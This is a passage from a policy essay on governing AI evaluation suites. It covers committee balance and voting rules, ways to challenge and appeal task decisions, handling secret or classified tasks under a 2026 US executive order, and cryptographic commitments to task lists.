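Private testing helps a developer in two ways: the developer can learn what voters like, and it can pick the variant that scored best. If 27 identical models each have a score with a standard error of 10 points, the top score will be about 20 points too high by luck alone. Real variants differ, so the developer also picks one that voters prefer. Scoring the released model only on fresh votes would remove the luck but not the real improvement, which might be little more than a pleasing style.

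LMArena replied that any developer could submit models for testing, that submitting more than a rival was not unfair, and that the paper contained errors, including an underestimate of the share of open models. LMArena had announced its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the dispute too. The reply is fair about formal access, but a university group with one model can't make much use of the right to test 27.

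LMArena rejected the call to publish the scores of unreleased models, but was open to changing how often each model appears. It had already tightened its policy that April, after Meta got a high ranking with a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one the public could download. In May 2025 LMArena raised $100 million from investors, which made it less dependent on universities and donations. But its product needs the newest models, so it still has good reason to keep their developers happy.

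### What a cap on seats can do

Standards bodies usually guard against packed committees by sorting members into *interest categories*, such as producers, users and public authorities, and capping each category's share of the seats. ANSI's traditional test for balance is that no category has more than a third of the seats on a committee for safety standards, or a majority on other committees. AARST, a US body that writes standards on radon gas, uses the one-third limit in its *Standards Development Policies and Procedures* (2026). In *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021) found no generally accepted definition of balance and large differences in how organisations apply it.

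Suppose an AI evaluation committee has 24 seats and caps developers at one-third, or eight. Another eight seats could still go to cloud companies that count as "users" or "infrastructure providers" but depend on developers for much of their growth. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, for example, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. The committee would satisfy the cap even though 16 of its members had similar interests.

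What those members could do depends on the voting rule. If everyone votes:

| Members voting together | If two-thirds must approve | If no more than a quarter may oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 8 developers | Need one more vote to block a change | Can block a change |
| 8 developers and 8 cloud companies | Can pass or block any change | Can block any change but need two more votes to pass one |
| 6 developers | Need three more votes to block a change | Need one more vote to block a change |

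A one-third cap therefore doesn't prevent a veto under the ISO rule. Developers with six of the 24 seats can't block a decision when everyone votes, but they can if one other member is absent, because six out of 23 is 26%. With five seats, they could block it only if at least five other members were absent. A committee should set its cap and its voting rule together, and apply the cap to votes cast as well as to seats.

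It also has to define the categories by financial interest, not by what a company calls itself. It could count an organisation as a developer if the organisation owns a large stake in one, sells one a large amount of computing, or receives much of its income from one. That would include the cloud companies, many consultants and some university laboratories. Good researchers at those laboratories would be annoyed, but they could still propose and review tasks without voting.

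ANSI requires a test for dominance only if somebody directly affected claims in writing that it has occurred. This saves work on committees where everyone gets along, but it works less well when the people with the most to lose are members of the public who have never heard of the committee. A regulator should therefore check the balance of an AI committee every year, even if nobody has complained.

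### Votes, disclosure and money

Giving each organisation one vote would have stopped Allied's 155 recruits and Qualcomm's consultants, as long as somebody knew who was paying them. It wouldn't have stopped the companies that joined the Swedish body, because each was a separate business. A one-vote rule can also silence an engineer who disagrees with their employer. IEEE 802 partly addressed this in its rules for counting a ballot by blocs, under which a single disapproval with a comment turned the whole bloc's vote into a disapproval. But that can also make blocking easier, and it is not obvious that a large company's vote should depend on its most sceptical employee.

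Not everyone liked the change. A June 2008 email thread, *need UC-EC second for Motion to return 802.20 to individual voting rights* (Sherman, 2008), was about giving members their individual votes back.

Disclosure takes little effort and the other safeguards depend on it, but it has to cover clients, shareholdings and research grants as well as employers. Someone also has to check what people disclose. ASME investigated its own officials and still missed the person who had helped draft the letter. For an AI suite, the public record should show who paid for each task, who has seen its answer, and how many unreleased variants of each model the maintainer has tested.

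Funding can be kept separate from decisions if companies pay fees, fixed several years ahead, into a common fund that an independent board spends. The contract should give the maintainer ownership of the tasks and the right to name its funders from the start. A company could still threaten to leave when the fees come up for renewal, so compulsory fees or public money would be safer. Independent funding matters even more for an industry-run AI body, where the companies funding it would also help write the rules.

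Paying for committee places could widen the range of voters. Under a 2012 regulation, the EU can fund groups that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses in European standards work. These groups can comment on drafts, but national bodies hold the votes. In AI evaluation the imbalance starts earlier, when benchmarks are written, since hardly any of the benchmark authors that Baack and colleagues counted worked for governments.

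Paying for travel isn't enough. The countries that ignored the October 2007 ballot could have voted without travelling, but they may have had nobody with time to study a technical correction. A useful grant would pay a specialist's salary for at least a year and cover the computing needed to run the tasks. The money should come from a government or an independent fund, because a company that pays for delegates is again packing the committee. Bryan wanted ISO to remove or demote members that don't vote, which makes sense for funded places as long as the members first get real help.

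### Why companies still belong in the room

Excluding developers altogether would probably make the tasks worse. Their staff know how models cheat, which software settings make a test fail for the wrong reason, and what new systems can nearly do. OpenAI's engineers found serious faults in SWE-bench Verified that earlier expert reviewers had missed, and SPEC relies on competing companies to notice programs that favour a rival's chips. A committee of outsiders could easily admit a task that no model can pass because a file is missing, then report that models still lack the skill it tests.

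Developers can supply all of that without controlling the vote. They could test every proposed task, submit objections and require a written answer, but a group in which they are a small minority would decide. The rule against members voting for tasks their own company proposed should also cover tasks the company paid for. Companies will complain that people who know less are overruling them, and sometimes they will be right, which is a good reason to publish their objections.

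The steel companies may also have had a valid concern about plastic conduit. There was scientific evidence that it was dangerous in a fire, and when the NFPA finally allowed it in 1984, it limited its use to buildings of up to three storeys. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission noted that giving a standards body accurate technical information about the dangers of a rival's product would not generally break antitrust law. Allied could have sent its fire engineers to the meeting to explain the danger, instead of sending its sales director's wife.

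## How a task or a decision is contested

A *challenge* is a formal claim that a task is faulty, unfair or irrelevant and that the maintainer should change or remove it. For example, a developer would challenge a laboratory task if it found a wrong answer in it. An *appeal* asks a different group to review a decision, usually because the decision body didn't follow its procedure. A biosecurity institute would appeal if the body dropped that laboratory task without answering the institute's objection. A suite needs both routes because a virologist who can spot a wrong answer may not be able to judge whether a committee followed its rules.

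These rules would be a reasonable starting point for a suite with a legal threshold:

| | Challenge to a task | Appeal against a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who may bring it | Anyone | Anyone who objected beforehand or whose model the decision affects |
| Evidence | Proof of the fault that a stranger can check | The rule, and records showing that the body broke it |
| Who hears it | Two specialists who didn't write the task | A panel that had no part in the decision |
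| Deadline | None to file, four weeks to decide | Four weeks to file, eight weeks to decide |
| What counts meanwhile | The task, unless the maintainer can reproduce the fault | The new decision, unless the panel suspends it |
| Past scores | The maintainer corrects them where it can | They stand until the body decides again |

The evidence needed to contest a task depends on the alleged fault. For a wrong answer, it could be a worked solution or a published source. For a broken environment, it would be a log and the steps to reproduce the failure. For a leak, it could be a web page containing the answer or a transcript in which a model recites it. A claim that a skill is irrelevant can't be proved in the same way, so it should go to the decision body at its next scheduled review.

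Past scores also need different treatment in each case. If an answer key was wrong, the maintainer can correct it and rescore every saved answer. If a file was missing, the maintainer has to run the models again, and some older ones may no longer be available. A leak doesn't affect models trained before it happened, so their scores can stand. If the body decides that a skill no longer matters, the change should apply only from the next version.

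Suspending every challenged task would make it easy for developers to avoid a legal duty. Removing six solved tasks is enough to lower a model's score from 62% to below a 60% threshold, so its developer could challenge six tasks and avoid the duty until the review ends. It would be better to keep counting challenged tasks during the review and publish the score with and without them. Reviewers should take a dispute first if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and can otherwise handle it in the usual order.

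### ANSI reviews only procedure

ANSI's *Rights to appeal in the American National Standards Process* describes up to three stages of appeal. Every accredited organisation must offer its own procedural appeal and tell people with unresolved objections about it in writing. Anyone who has completed that appeal can appeal to ANSI's Board of Standards Review within 15 working days of learning that the board has approved the standard. The fee is $1,200, which ANSI can waive or reduce for hardship. Each side gets 30 minutes and can use only facts already in the record. The last stage is the ANSI Appeals Board, which holds a hearing only if the written case suggests that the decision was clearly wrong.

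The Board of Standards Review considers whether technical objections got a fair hearing, but it doesn't judge technical content. In August, for example, ANSI (2026) decided Andrew Sulner's appeal against the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' training standard for forensic document examiners. Older guidance had let trainees take two years full-time or up to four years part-time. Sulner argued that the new standard dropped the part-time option because examiners who had trained full-time dominated the committee. The Academy replied that the standard was still flexible.

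Sulner and six others had complained in writing of dominance in January 2024, and the Academy had no record that anyone had investigated. A panel of six people from other standards organisations suspended the approval while it considered the case, then reversed the approval. The panel noted that one interest can dominate even a committee with balanced numbers, but it didn't decide whether that had happened here. It also refused to order the Academy to restore the part-time option, because that would have meant directing the content of the standard. The Academy can investigate the complaint, document its findings and submit the same text again.

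Sulner got a hearing ten weeks after filing the appeal, but the original complaint had gone unanswered for more than two years. A procedural appeal like this would suit a dispute over how a committee set the balance between coding and laboratory work. It wouldn't help a developer whose model lost points to a wrong answer key, because the committee may have followed every rule when it approved the key.

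### ISO can review substance, but needn't hear the case

At ISO and IEC, only national bodies can appeal, so a company or university has to persuade its own country's body to appeal. The national body has eight weeks from the decision to do so. An appeal can go from a subcommittee to its parent committee, then to the technical management board, and finally to the council board. It can concern technical or administrative matters, including claims that a decision harms trade, safety, health or the environment. Appeals about drafts have to involve a question of principle or a risk to the reputation of ISO or IEC. Work on a draft continues during an appeal, up to and including the final vote.

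The Office Open XML appeals of 2008 tested an earlier version of this system. South Africa, Brazil, India and Venezuela appealed after Microsoft's document format won approval. According to domain-b's *Brazil, India, South Africa challenge Microsoft Open Office standard* (2008), the countries complained that the five-day Geneva meeting was too short and that many changes went to a vote without discussion. They also said that national bodies still hadn't received the final text more than a month after the deadline. *South Africa Appeals OOXML Adoption* explains that the standard couldn't go ahead until ISO and IEC had dealt with the appeal.

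The chief executives of ISO and IEC argued, in a recommendation to their boards on the appeals, that the process had followed the rules and that the votes of national bodies had decided the outcome (reproduced in pbokelly, 2008). The ballot paper, which Groklaw (2008) published, let board members vote either to take each appeal no further or to set up a conciliation panel. None of the appeals got the two-thirds support it needed to continue, according to the official announcement reprinted in *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008). ISO and IEC cleared the standard for publication on 15 August. Mackie (2008) noted that they gave no further explanation of why the claims had not convinced the boards.

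The appeals delayed the standard for nearly three months without reaching a conciliation panel. The chief executives' point about national votes is a weak answer to the complaint, because a vote isn't evidence that the meeting before it was fair. The two-thirds rule was also strange, since the appellants needed two-thirds of the board members just to get a panel, while a little over a quarter of the voting countries could have blocked the standard itself. The complaints may have been wrong, but their rejection is poor evidence that they were.

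ISO also lost some trust over the dispute. *SA joins ISO dissent over Microsoft decision* (Mail & Guardian, 2008) reported that six ISO members, including South Africa, questioned the organisation's relevance afterwards. The 2026 rules are better in one respect, because the technical management board must now invite both sides to argue their case and treat them equally.

### The IETF allows both kinds of appeal

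Anyone who takes part in the IETF can appeal a decision. The dispute goes first to the working group's chairs, then to an area director, who oversees several groups, then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). A statement from the IESG (2025) confirms that appeals can be technical as well as procedural. An appeal must be made within two months of the decision becoming public, and must identify the decision, the grounds and the remedy sought.

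A long dispute over web encryption shows how a decision can be contested. In April 2025 the chairs of a working group declared rough consensus to adopt a draft on ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. The draft used ML-KEM without an older method as a backup. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein complained that there had been no consensus. The chairs disagreed, and in June he took the complaint to the area directors.

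One of them, Paul Wouters, refused to process the complaint, partly because it included a statement rejecting the IETF's right to modify contributions. On 1 October, the IESG upheld this refusal in *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025) and gave Bernstein 14 days to refile, without deciding whether there had been consensus. It acknowledged that Wouters could have disregarded the statement. After a second appeal, the IESG asked for an evaluation of the consensus itself. The evaluation, in IETF (2025), supported the chairs' declaration of consensus more than six months after the original complaint.

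Bernstein appealed to the IAB in April 2026 and lost again. *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* quotes a later clarification that the IAB had not found the chairs' decision to be outside their discretion. That is a narrower question than whether the chairs were right. In this case the IETF's appeals looked more procedural at each level, although its rules allow arguments about substance. Meanwhile the draft moved forward, and the IESG's *Last Call* (2026) invited final comments on it by 13 August.

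Bernstein could have removed the statement and saved several months. Still, a dispute over paperwork shouldn't delay an evaluation suite's review of a possible fault. The maintainer can ask for a corrected form while specialists check the task.

### How MLPerf companies object to results

MLPerf has a different kind of dispute, in which companies object to each other's results. After the submission deadline, companies can inspect one another's results and code, but the public can't. To object, a company has to identify the offending code and the rule it breaks by a fixed deadline. The other company can respond or admit the problem. A review committee, which includes the companies that submitted results, then decides by consensus or vote. If the committee upholds the objection, the other company has to fix the problem. If the fix isn't good enough, the committee can ask that company to withdraw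 the result or move it to the "open" division, which has looser rules.

This is a cheap way to get expert scrutiny, and it catches mistakes before anyone uses the results in an advertisement. But the companies mostly look for mistakes that raised a rival's score, because nobody gains from pointing out that a rival's machine deserved a better one.

### How honest challenges can bias a score

Suppose 10 of a suite's 100 tasks are faulty. Five reject even correct solutions, and five accept even wrong ones. A developer that wants a high score has good reason to challenge the first five and say nothing about the others.

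In the worst case, its model can solve all five tasks that reject correct solutions and none of the five that accept wrong ones. If it also solves 55 of the 90 sound tasks, its true score is 60%. Its official score is also 60%, because the two kinds of fault cancel out. The second column below shows what happens when the maintainer repairs only some of the faults. The third column is for a more typical model, which can solve 60% of each group of tasks.

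| Tasks repaired | Worst case | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 59% |
| Only those that reject correct solutions | 65% | 62% |
| Only those that accept wrong solutions | 55% | 57% |
| All ten | 60% | 60% |

So the corrected score can be up to five points too high, and in the worst case the uncorrected score was more accurate. If a score of 60% triggers a legal duty, the developer would challenge only the tasks that accept wrong solutions. Its score would then be 55% or 57%, and the developer would avoid a duty that should apply to it. In the typical case, removing the faulty tasks instead of repairing them gives almost the same scores (62.1% and 56.8%).

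These challenges are all correct and reviewers would be right to uphold them, but the bias comes from the faults that nobody reported.

An audit can be one-sided without any bad motive. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at problems that a model had struggled with, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct fixes but is likely to miss tests that accept bad ones.

### Finding the faults nobody reports

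A random audit is equally likely to catch either kind of fault, but a small one misses many. If the maintainer checks 30 of the 100 tasks, it will find an average of 1.5 faults of each kind, with a 16% chance of missing all five tasks that accept wrong solutions. A random audit also can't fully undo the effect of a selective challenge. If the developer has already had five faults of its choosing repaired, and the maintainer then audits 30 of the other 95 tasks, it will find an average of about 1.6 of the remaining five faults. The worst-case error then falls only from 5 points to 3.4.

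For a suite with legal force, the maintainer should probably check every task. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro covered more than 700 tasks, so checking 100 is manageable. The maintainer could then publish all the corrections together in a new version. Until then, it could show how each confirmed fault would change the scores, so that a developer near the threshold doesn't have to wait for the new version to see the effect on its own score.

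Rival developers can find some of the faulty tests when a suite's scores are used in a public ranking. If a weak test helps one company's model more than another's, the second company has a reason to report it. This check is weaker when the scores are used for a legal threshold, because every developer near the threshold may want a lower score. Someone with no stake in the scores, such as a university group paid by the regulator, then has to look for the tests that reject correct solutions.

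Rewards can encourage more people to report faulty tasks. Humanity's Last Exam had a public bug bounty, and a regulator could fund one that covers both tests that reject correct solutions and tests that accept wrong ones. The reward should perhaps be higher for tests that accept wrong solutions, because people rarely look closely at a task that a model has passed. Challengers would need transcripts of successful runs as well as failed ones. The maintainer should pay only after somebody else has confirmed the fault, and should never pay the task's author or their close colleagues, who could otherwise plant errors and collect the reward.

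### Preventing delay without shutting people out

A company that wants to delay a legal duty could file dozens of weak challenges or appeal every decision to the last stage. It has much less to gain from this if disputed tasks still count during the review. The maintainer can also merge duplicate challenges and refuse to reopen a case without new evidence.

Limits on length help too. The IAB (2026) won't process "egregiously verbose" appeals, but it lets people file a new version within 14 days, or by the original deadline if that is later. This seems fair, especially now that a language model can quickly write a hundred plausible complaints. Asking for a short, reproducible proof would filter appeals even better, since a student with a genuine counterexample can provide one as easily as a large company can.

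Fees work less well. ANSI's $1,200 fee is negligible for a leading AI developer but a lot for a student, even with a hardship waiver. A suite's organisers could instead limit each organisation to, say, five undecided challenges at a time, and allow more for those whose earlier challenges succeeded. They would have to ask challengers who is paying them, or a developer could get around the limit by hiring consultants.

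Outsiders also need enough information to know that something is wrong. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend a contact person and a timeline for appeals against retiring a benchmark, and a maintainer could offer both for challenges to tasks. The maintainer should publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting a challenge, so that the next person who notices the same problem can see what the reviewers checked.

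## How to decide about tasks that must stay secret

A decision about a task is much harder to explain in public when the task must stay secret. A maintainer might keep a *held-out task* from developers and the public to prevent contamination, which happens when a model is trained on the task. A maintainer might also hide a task because its content is dangerous. For example, if a task asks for a working attack on a hospital's computers, the answer key would be useful to a criminal.

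When tasks are secret, fewer people can check them for mistakes. FutureHouse could check the answers in Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI's engineers could check the tests in SWE-bench Verified, because they could read the tasks. Suppose a model has the skills to solve 62% of a secret suite, but 10 of the 100 tasks have faulty tests that reject every solution. If those tasks are otherwise typical, the model scores about 56%, which is below the 60% at which a legal duty starts. Its developer has no reason to complain, and nobody else can see the faulty tests.

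| | Held out to prevent contamination | Secret because the content is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Who must not see the task | Developers, and anyone who might post it online | Anyone who might misuse it |
| Who can check it | Any independent expert who signs a confidentiality agreement | For classified tasks, only experts with a security clearance |
| When the secrecy can end | When the task retires | Perhaps never |
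| What a leak does | Makes scores too high until the maintainer replaces the task | May help an attacker even after the maintainer replaces the task |

A maintainer that treats both kinds alike will probably hide too much. A held-out programming puzzle doesn't need an intelligence agency's protection.

### Private tasks with a public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues argue that a benchmark should keep its content private and its design public. The content is the questions, answer keys, the rule for judging an answer and the formula that combines the results into one score. The design is the skill the benchmark should measure and the evidence that its scores reflect that skill.

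The evidence for hiding content includes a test of GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The model solved all ten older problems and none of the ten recent ones. The gap is too large to be chance, although the recent problems may also have been harder.

Two economic models also give reasons to keep tasks secret. In a model by Braverman and Garg, people can spend effort to look better on a test without being better. The best trade-off between accurate results and wasted effort requires some randomness in the test, which a hidden and changing set of tasks would provide. In a model by Ederer and colleagues, the tester announces two possible sets of weights for the skills tested and picks one at random, so anyone who dislikes risk has to work on every skill. This can outperform the best fully open rule if test-takers know their own strengths better than the tester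 does.

The SAT, an American college entrance exam, comes close to what Truong and colleagues want. The College Board keeps the current questions secret but publishes what the exam covers and how well scores predict college grades. NIST similarly tests every company's face-recognition software on data the companies can't see, then publishes its methods, error rates and an analysis of demographic bias.

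Scale AI hides more of its SEAL leaderboards, including the detailed content of each test. Truong and colleagues point out that Scale AI also supplies training data to clients, so its private tasks may resemble material those clients have already used. Stanford publishes nearly everything in its HELM suite despite the risk of contamination, but withholds some items from the medical version to protect patients.

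These cases show that an evaluation can keep its tasks private and make its design public, but not that this combination works better. Truong and colleagues didn't count the faults in private and public benchmarks or measure how much people trusted them. NIST's good reputation may come more from having nothing to sell than from this combination.

Before their proposal could support a legal threshold, it would also need to make that threshold and the category weights public, even if every task is secret. They would hide the scoring thresholds and the formula for the combined score, because developers can tune their models to a known formula. But in the earlier example, changing the category weights alone moved a model's score from 55% to 60%. If the weights were secret, the model's developer couldn't work out whether it had a legal duty, and the public couldn't tell whether somebody had picked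 the weights to suit a particular company.

Keeping tasks private also takes continuing work, because a tester who uses a developer's online service sends that developer the full text of every task. Truong and colleagues recommend replacing tasks regularly, generating new ones automatically or limiting how often models see them. A tester could instead run a copy of the model on its own computers, but the developer may refuse to provide one because somebody could steal it.

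### What Executive Order 14409 does

The US government has chosen to classify its tests of AI models' hacking ability. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the system in section 3. These are the provisions that matter most for task selection:

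- **Section 3(a)** requires a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials.
- **Section 3(b)** requires a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners.
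- **Section 3(c)** states that nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.
- **Section 5(c)** states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

The order doesn't define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. It also contains no task list, numerical threshold or rule for retiring a task. The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, such as companies that operate critical infrastructure, so the public may wait longer.

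It isn't entirely clear what the NSA's director decides. The order gives the director "such a determination" right after a sentence about both setting the threshold and sharing assessments "as appropriate". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) follows the usual reading, that the director decides which models meet the threshold. But in a letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd (2026) read it as the power to decide when to share the assessments.

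Developers can choose whether to join the framework, but they can't opt out of the benchmarking. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that they may never learn how the NSA assessed their models. Section 5(c) prevents a developer that suspects a faulty task from suing under the order, though such clauses are standard in executive orders and don't cancel rights under other laws. The order also offers no appeal like those at ANSI or the IETF.

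### How officials have used their powers

The government soon showed that it also had compulsory tools. On 12 June, a Commerce Department bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. This account comes from Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed in the non-profit's lawsuit against the government. The bureau used export-control powers, not the new order, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit new models to vetted partners. After these events, a developer might hesitate to refuse a voluntary review.

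On 4 August, officials discussed the framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. According to Defense One, the White House told developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. That is an odd gap in a system for managing hacking risks, since a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

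More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Protect Democracy sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which section 5(c) doesn't affect. The group argued that the order classifies only the benchmarking, and that the framework appeared to be unclassified because officials had shown it to companies.

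On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and its index, which list 30 records totalling 60 pages:

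- The framework itself takes up seven pages and has the date 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order from May is the only record the government cites on its legal authority.
- The other 28 records, mostly emails, tell AI companies which trusted partners may have early access to a covered model.

The government's grounds for secrecy include national security, confidential business information and legal privilege. Some of this secrecy may be justified, because a list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking tool would interest foreign spies. The case for withholding the entire framework from the public seems weaker, because competing companies have discussed it with officials. The emails start on 25 June, so officials were apparently clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

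In an Axios report on 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime. He didn't name the models, give the reasons or mention the order, so it is unclear whether any test score played a part. Two days later, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett (2026) reported that the agency disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause research on encryption. The alleged request is a separate issue from the rejected models.

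If VandeHei is right, the government is stopping some releases even though the order explicitly does not require approval. Outsiders can't tell whether those models crossed the threshold, raised some other concern or came from a company that had annoyed the government. The last is plausible, since Defense One reported that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax some limits on military use.

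### The security case and its critics

There are good security reasons to hide the tasks. A realistic hacking task may contain an unfixed software flaw. Hickok (2026) accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal AI companies' work on breaking encryption. He also called the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models for such dangers.

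Hickok mainly objects that almost nobody can check the result. The order doesn't require unclassified reports to Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Researchers, journalists and smaller AI companies can't find out how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside experts can catch errors. It also criticises the lack of published criteria for trusted partners.

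The NSA has another interest in the outcome. Its deputy director told a conference in August that it wanted access to "all the models". According to Defense One, the agency has been using a version of Mythos experimentally to test military defences and look for weaknesses in foreign networks. A low threshold would bring more models into the framework and might give the NSA early access to more of them. On a standards committee, it would count as a user as well as a public authority. This is a good reason to have somebody else check its assessments, though it doesn't mean they are wrong.

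Officials have also reportedly told a civilian agency, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its test findings. In response, Budd supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible, noting that its public reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned businesses about security flaws. The Congressional Research Service points out that NIST's earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency either.

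Security is a strong reason to keep attack code, answer keys and detailed transcripts secret. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the rules on who decides, when a task is retired and what a developer can do about a mistake, because an adversary learns little from them. Publishing those rules could also teach a developer or a member of Congress a lot.

### What outsiders can check

The easiest remedy is to publish a specification of the suite without the tasks. It would list the skills covered, the number of tasks and the weight for each skill, the threshold, and the checks a task must pass before it is admitted. For a hacking suite, the categories may have to be broad, because a precise list of attacks would help an adversary. Outsiders could then debate the mix of coding and laboratory work that decides where a legal line falls. They still couldn't spot a bad task, because finding faults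 like those in SWE-bench Verified requires reading the tests.

*Sample tasks* let people see the style and difficulty of a suite, and let developers check that their software runs properly. A maintainer choosing the samples will probably pick its best tasks, so a random draw is more informative. If 10 of 100 tasks are faulty, a random draw of ten will include at least one faulty task about two-thirds of the time. But even if 25 were faulty, there would be a 5% chance that all ten looked fine. Published tasks also can't stay in a held-out suite, and a random draw could make dangerous material public.

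*Cleared outside reviewers* can read the dangerous tasks too. They could solve each task without seeing the answer key, examine the scoring and read transcripts from several models. But few people have both the right skills and a clearance, and the government that runs the test also controls the clearances. In the earlier example, only three of 12 qualified virus experts didn't work for developers. If only one of those three had a clearance, that person would have to check everything alone. Reviewers can't show the public what they found, but they should at least have the right to publish how many tasks they checked, how many were faulty and how many the agency fixed. Reviewers of ordinary held-out tasks don't need a clearance, so maintainers have little excuse for not using them.

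The Federation of American Scientists suggests using *federally funded research and development centres* as assessors. These organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and limits on their outside work mean they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

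This would add a technical check, but the proposed centres already work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre that found many faults in the NSA's tasks would be criticising part of a major customer. It would be safer if Congress chose and paid the centre and received its full classified report. Even then, the public would have to trust the centre's summary.

### Proving that nobody swapped the tasks

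A *cryptographic commitment* lets a maintainer fix its task list in public without revealing it. It would work like this:

1. Before testing any model, the maintainer puts each task, with its answer key and scoring rule, in a separate file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs each file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string.
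3. It publishes all the strings with the suite's version number.
4. Later, it gives a file to a reviewer, a court or the public. They compute the string again and compare it with the published one.

If the strings match, the maintainer almost certainly hasn't changed the task. The random number stops outsiders from confirming a guess about what a task contains. Without it, somebody who suspected that a task was one of a million possible puzzles could hash them all in seconds and look for a match. Using two unrelated hash functions would be an easy precaution against someone finding a second file that matches, given the progress on code-breaking that VandeHei reported.

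Commitments make random checks more useful. If reviewers draw ten tasks only after the maintainer has published its strings, the maintainer can't clean up those ten beforehand. But a faulty task also produces a valid string, so a commitment can't show that a task is good. It also doesn't prove that the maintainer used the committed tasks in the test or scored the answers honestly. To check that, reviewers would need saved transcripts and enough access to repeat some runs.

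*Release after retirement* lets everyone eventually read a held-out task. This gives the maintainer a reason to be careful from the start, because it knows critics will see its work. But the check comes late. Under the rolling replacement described earlier, each task would stay secret for two and a half years, and developers would release hundreds of models in that time. The maintainer could correct old scores, but that wouldn't undo the burden of a duty that should never have applied or the harm from a dangerous model that wrongly escaped one.

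Some of the most important tasks would also stay secret for longest. A maintainer can't publish anchor tasks while it still needs them to compare versions, or saturated tasks while a regulator still uses them to check for a dangerous skill. Some dangerous tasks may never be safe to release. A software flaw is much less useful to attackers once nearly everyone has installed the fix, but there is no equivalent fix for a method of making a virus more infectious.

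### Giving reasons for each secret task

A decision body should decide on secrecy separately for each task. Anyone who wants to keep a task secret should state whether the concern is contamination or danger, describe the likely harm from a leak, and propose a date to review the decision. Someone who didn't write the task should approve the request. The maintainer can then publish how many tasks are secret for each reason without describing any of them.

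The decision body also needs to know how much a legal result depends on tasks that outsiders can't check. Suppose 20 of a suite's 100 tasks are classified, and a score of 60% triggers a legal duty. A model solves 44 of the 80 other tasks (55%) and 18 of the 20 classified ones (90%), so it scores 62% overall and crosses the threshold only because of the classified tasks. That result may be right if those tasks measure the most dangerous skill, but it could also occur because several of them accept wrong solutions. Independent cleared reviewers should check all 20 before the duty takes effect, and the developer should at least learn that the classified tasks decided the result.

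## How a choice of tasks gains legal force

The worked examples so far have assumed a law that imposes a duty at a fixed score of 60%. The EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, contain no such score, but both require developers to assess the dangers of their models. The EU's law also lets regulators use benchmarks to decide which developers have extra duties.

A suite can gain legal force through four different links:

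| Link | Who picks the tasks | What makes a new task count in law |
|---|---|---|
| The law names the test | Whoever maintains the named test | A new law, or nothing at all if the law refers to the "current version" |
| A regulator adopts a list | The regulator, usually with expert advice | A formal decision by the regulator |
| Following a standard creates a presumption of conformity | A standards committee | The regulator's acceptance of the new standard |
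| The law requires "state of the art" evaluation | The company, at first | A change in what experts consider good practice |

A *presumption of conformity* means that a company counts as obeying the law if it follows the standard. It can use another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough.

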